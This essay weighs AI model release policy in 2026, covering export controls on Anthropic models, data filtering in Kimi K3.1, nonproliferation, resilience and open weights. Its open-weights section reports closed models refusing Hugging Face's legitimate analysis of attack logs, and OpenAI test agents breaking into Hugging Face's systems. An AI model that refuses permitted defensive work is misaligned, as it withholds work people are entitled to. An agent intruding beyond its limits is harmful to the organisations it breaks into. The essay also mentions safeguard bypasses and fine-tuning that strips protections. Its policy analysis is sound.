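Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that Lightwell, a clearinghouse run by the software companies IBM and Red Hat, fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries in its first months. Its backers committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Lightwell also adapts fixes to older versions of software for paying customers, so it may not help the most vulnerable users.

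### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June the US government restricted access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

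US export controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

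In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose. They were designed for goods and technical information that cross borders, but people abroad can use Anthropic's models while the weights stay in the United States.

For eighteen days, the controls kept both attackers and most defenders from using the models. It is unknown whether they prevented any attacks. If Anthropic was right about the other public models, attackers had alternatives throughout. Uren (2026) argued at the time, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made such restrictions pointless. That was premature for the most advanced attacks, because the best open model a month later was still well behind on hacking tests. By August, the claim was closer to the truth.

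### Removing dangerous knowledge from an open model

A developer can also publish a model after trying to make it less dangerous. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

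Attackers may be able to restore what Moonshot removed. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that filtering training data makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering, but the protection still fails after a fairly small amount of further training. Casper also counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that people had deliberately altered to remove safeguards. Someone with little skill could download one of those.

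Filtering still slows a determined attacker somewhat and may deter a casual one. But defenders need much of the same knowledge to find and fix flaws, so filtering hinders them too. The overlap may be smaller in biology, because hospitals can treat patients and companies can design vaccines without knowing how to assemble a pandemic virus.

### Nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, as governments try to keep nuclear material away from them. Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track where the chips go. Chips could report their location and shut down if smuggled abroad. AI companies would guard their models' weights against theft and give risky capabilities only to people, such as virologists, whose identity and need they had checked. Countries would also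 agree not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan does not depend on keeping secrets from great powers. They think that protecting model weights from the most capable governments would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They fear publication more than theft by a rival state, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use a biological weapon.

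Toner accepts much of the reasoning behind the plan, including that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she doubts that controls can work for long, because the cost of any given capability keeps falling. In Commey's model, this falling cost would make λ rise every year instead of staying constant, so the same controls would gain less and less time.

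Hendrycks and colleagues want several layers of controls, so that a second may catch an attacker who gets past the first. They do not claim that any single control is foolproof. Layering is a fair answer to the objection that controls sometimes fail, but it doesn't answer Toner's point that the controls would have to become more intrusive every year.

The two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. Toner supports limited delays to lengthen the adaptation buffer. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, also want only a delay of a year or two, along with better protection against theft. They often expect AI to advance so fast that a longer ban would be irrelevant, and they worry at least as much about AI escaping human control, which her argument does not cover.

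### Resilience

In 2024 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge an open model by how much risk it adds beyond what its substitutes already pose. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

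Criminal groups, like other organisations, need time to change how they work, which gives defenders longer to prepare. But Glasswing suggests that defenders' organisations can be even slower, at least where volunteers do the work. Saxe concludes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that policy should focus on helping defenders adopt AI faster, even if attackers sometimes get access to the best closed models as a result.

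Resilience is compatible with some restrictions. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes tighter checks at the points where attackers must turn a digital capability into a physical one, such as when they order synthetic DNA. Screening these orders would work whichever model the attacker had used and wouldn't require monitoring what people do on their own computers, but it would miss attackers who could make the DNA themselves.

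### The case for open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The companies acknowledged that open models carry real risks, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

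The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. The closed models it tried refused, because the records contained real attack code and the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company finished the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records private. In The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called the case a clear example of how open models make defence easier.

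The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but not that everyone else must have it too. Commey suggests giving organisations such as hospitals and power companies a private copy of a vetted model, or giving identified investigators an emergency mode without the usual refusals. Either would have worked for Hugging Face if it had been arranged beforehand. But a small organisation that nobody thought to include would still lack access, whereas anyone with suitable computers can download open weights.

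Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He expected more attacks but no disaster, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect. At the end of October, after a run of serious disclosures, he wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes software companies would have to make.

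The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence for Lambert's view than it looks. By August, Mozilla and other companies had spent four months fixing flaws with Mythos Preview's help. Attackers with the same model in April would have found those flaws still open. But if VulnCheck's count is roughly right, many of the flaws found in open-source projects were as exposed in August as in April, and the calm despite that exposure does support Lambert. An earlier Interconnects article, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, called the delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a blessing, but the measured lags are now mostly shorter than that.

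In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that some defenders of open weights want the law to let anyone publish any model, however dangerous, and also to prevent catastrophes. He argues that it cannot do both. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* agrees that open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run but sees no need to ban them immediately. If the best closed models stay six months ahead, people can have six months' warning, though it would help only if somebody acted on it in that time.

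### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can stop selling access to a model, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that publishing a model's weights would do 10 units of good a year for five years, and a 10% chance that it would instead do 60 units of harm a year. On average, publishing now is worth 15 units, while waiting a year to find out which is true, and then publishing only if the model proves harmless, is worth 36.

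Waiting a year helps only if the company learns something in that time, which it can do by studying misuse of its closed model. CBS News reports, for example, that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and strengthened its safeguards based on what it found. But waiting does not prevent harm if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model the next day.

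Keeping weights private is not fully reversible either. A single theft could put them on the internet, and society would then face the harms of publication before defenders had time to prepare. Commey allows for one-time losses under controlled access, from events such as a break-in at the company or political interference. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of his combinations when he set these losses low and in 12.7% when he set them high.

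### Power in few hands

Restricting a capability to a few holders lowers the hazard rate only if those holders are not much more dangerous than the people excluded. If 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined hazard is about 1% a year. The hazard would be the same if only five companies or governments had the capability and each had a 0.2% yearly chance of using it to seize power, with equally bad results. Bostrom's proposal for preventive policing has the same problem.

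A milder form of the problem appeared in 2026, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to officials picking the customers. But companies have their own reasons to restrict access. Commey points out that controlled access brings in subscriptions and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it improves security. A developer may therefore keep its model closed for longer than is good for society.

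Open models reduce this dependence. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that having many models could spread power more widely and keep everyone from thinking in the same way. But he notes that the defenders of openness have their own interests. Nvidia sells more chips when many organisations train and run models, and Hugging Face's business is sharing models. Commey adds that a company may publish weights to undercut a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

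Publishing weights also spreads power less than download counts suggest, because most people would have to rent computers to run the largest open models. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and any of them can stop publishing the weights of its newest models.

Defender-first release also concentrates power, but for a limited time. Commey would tie public release to results, such as tested fixes and protected open-source software, and would review the decision whenever a rival published a comparable model. These conditions would protect users better than a fixed date, which can arrive before the fixes are ready. But they would also let a developer that profits from exclusivity keep the model closed until the fixes are finished. By VulnCheck's count, Glasswing's open-source fixes could take many years.
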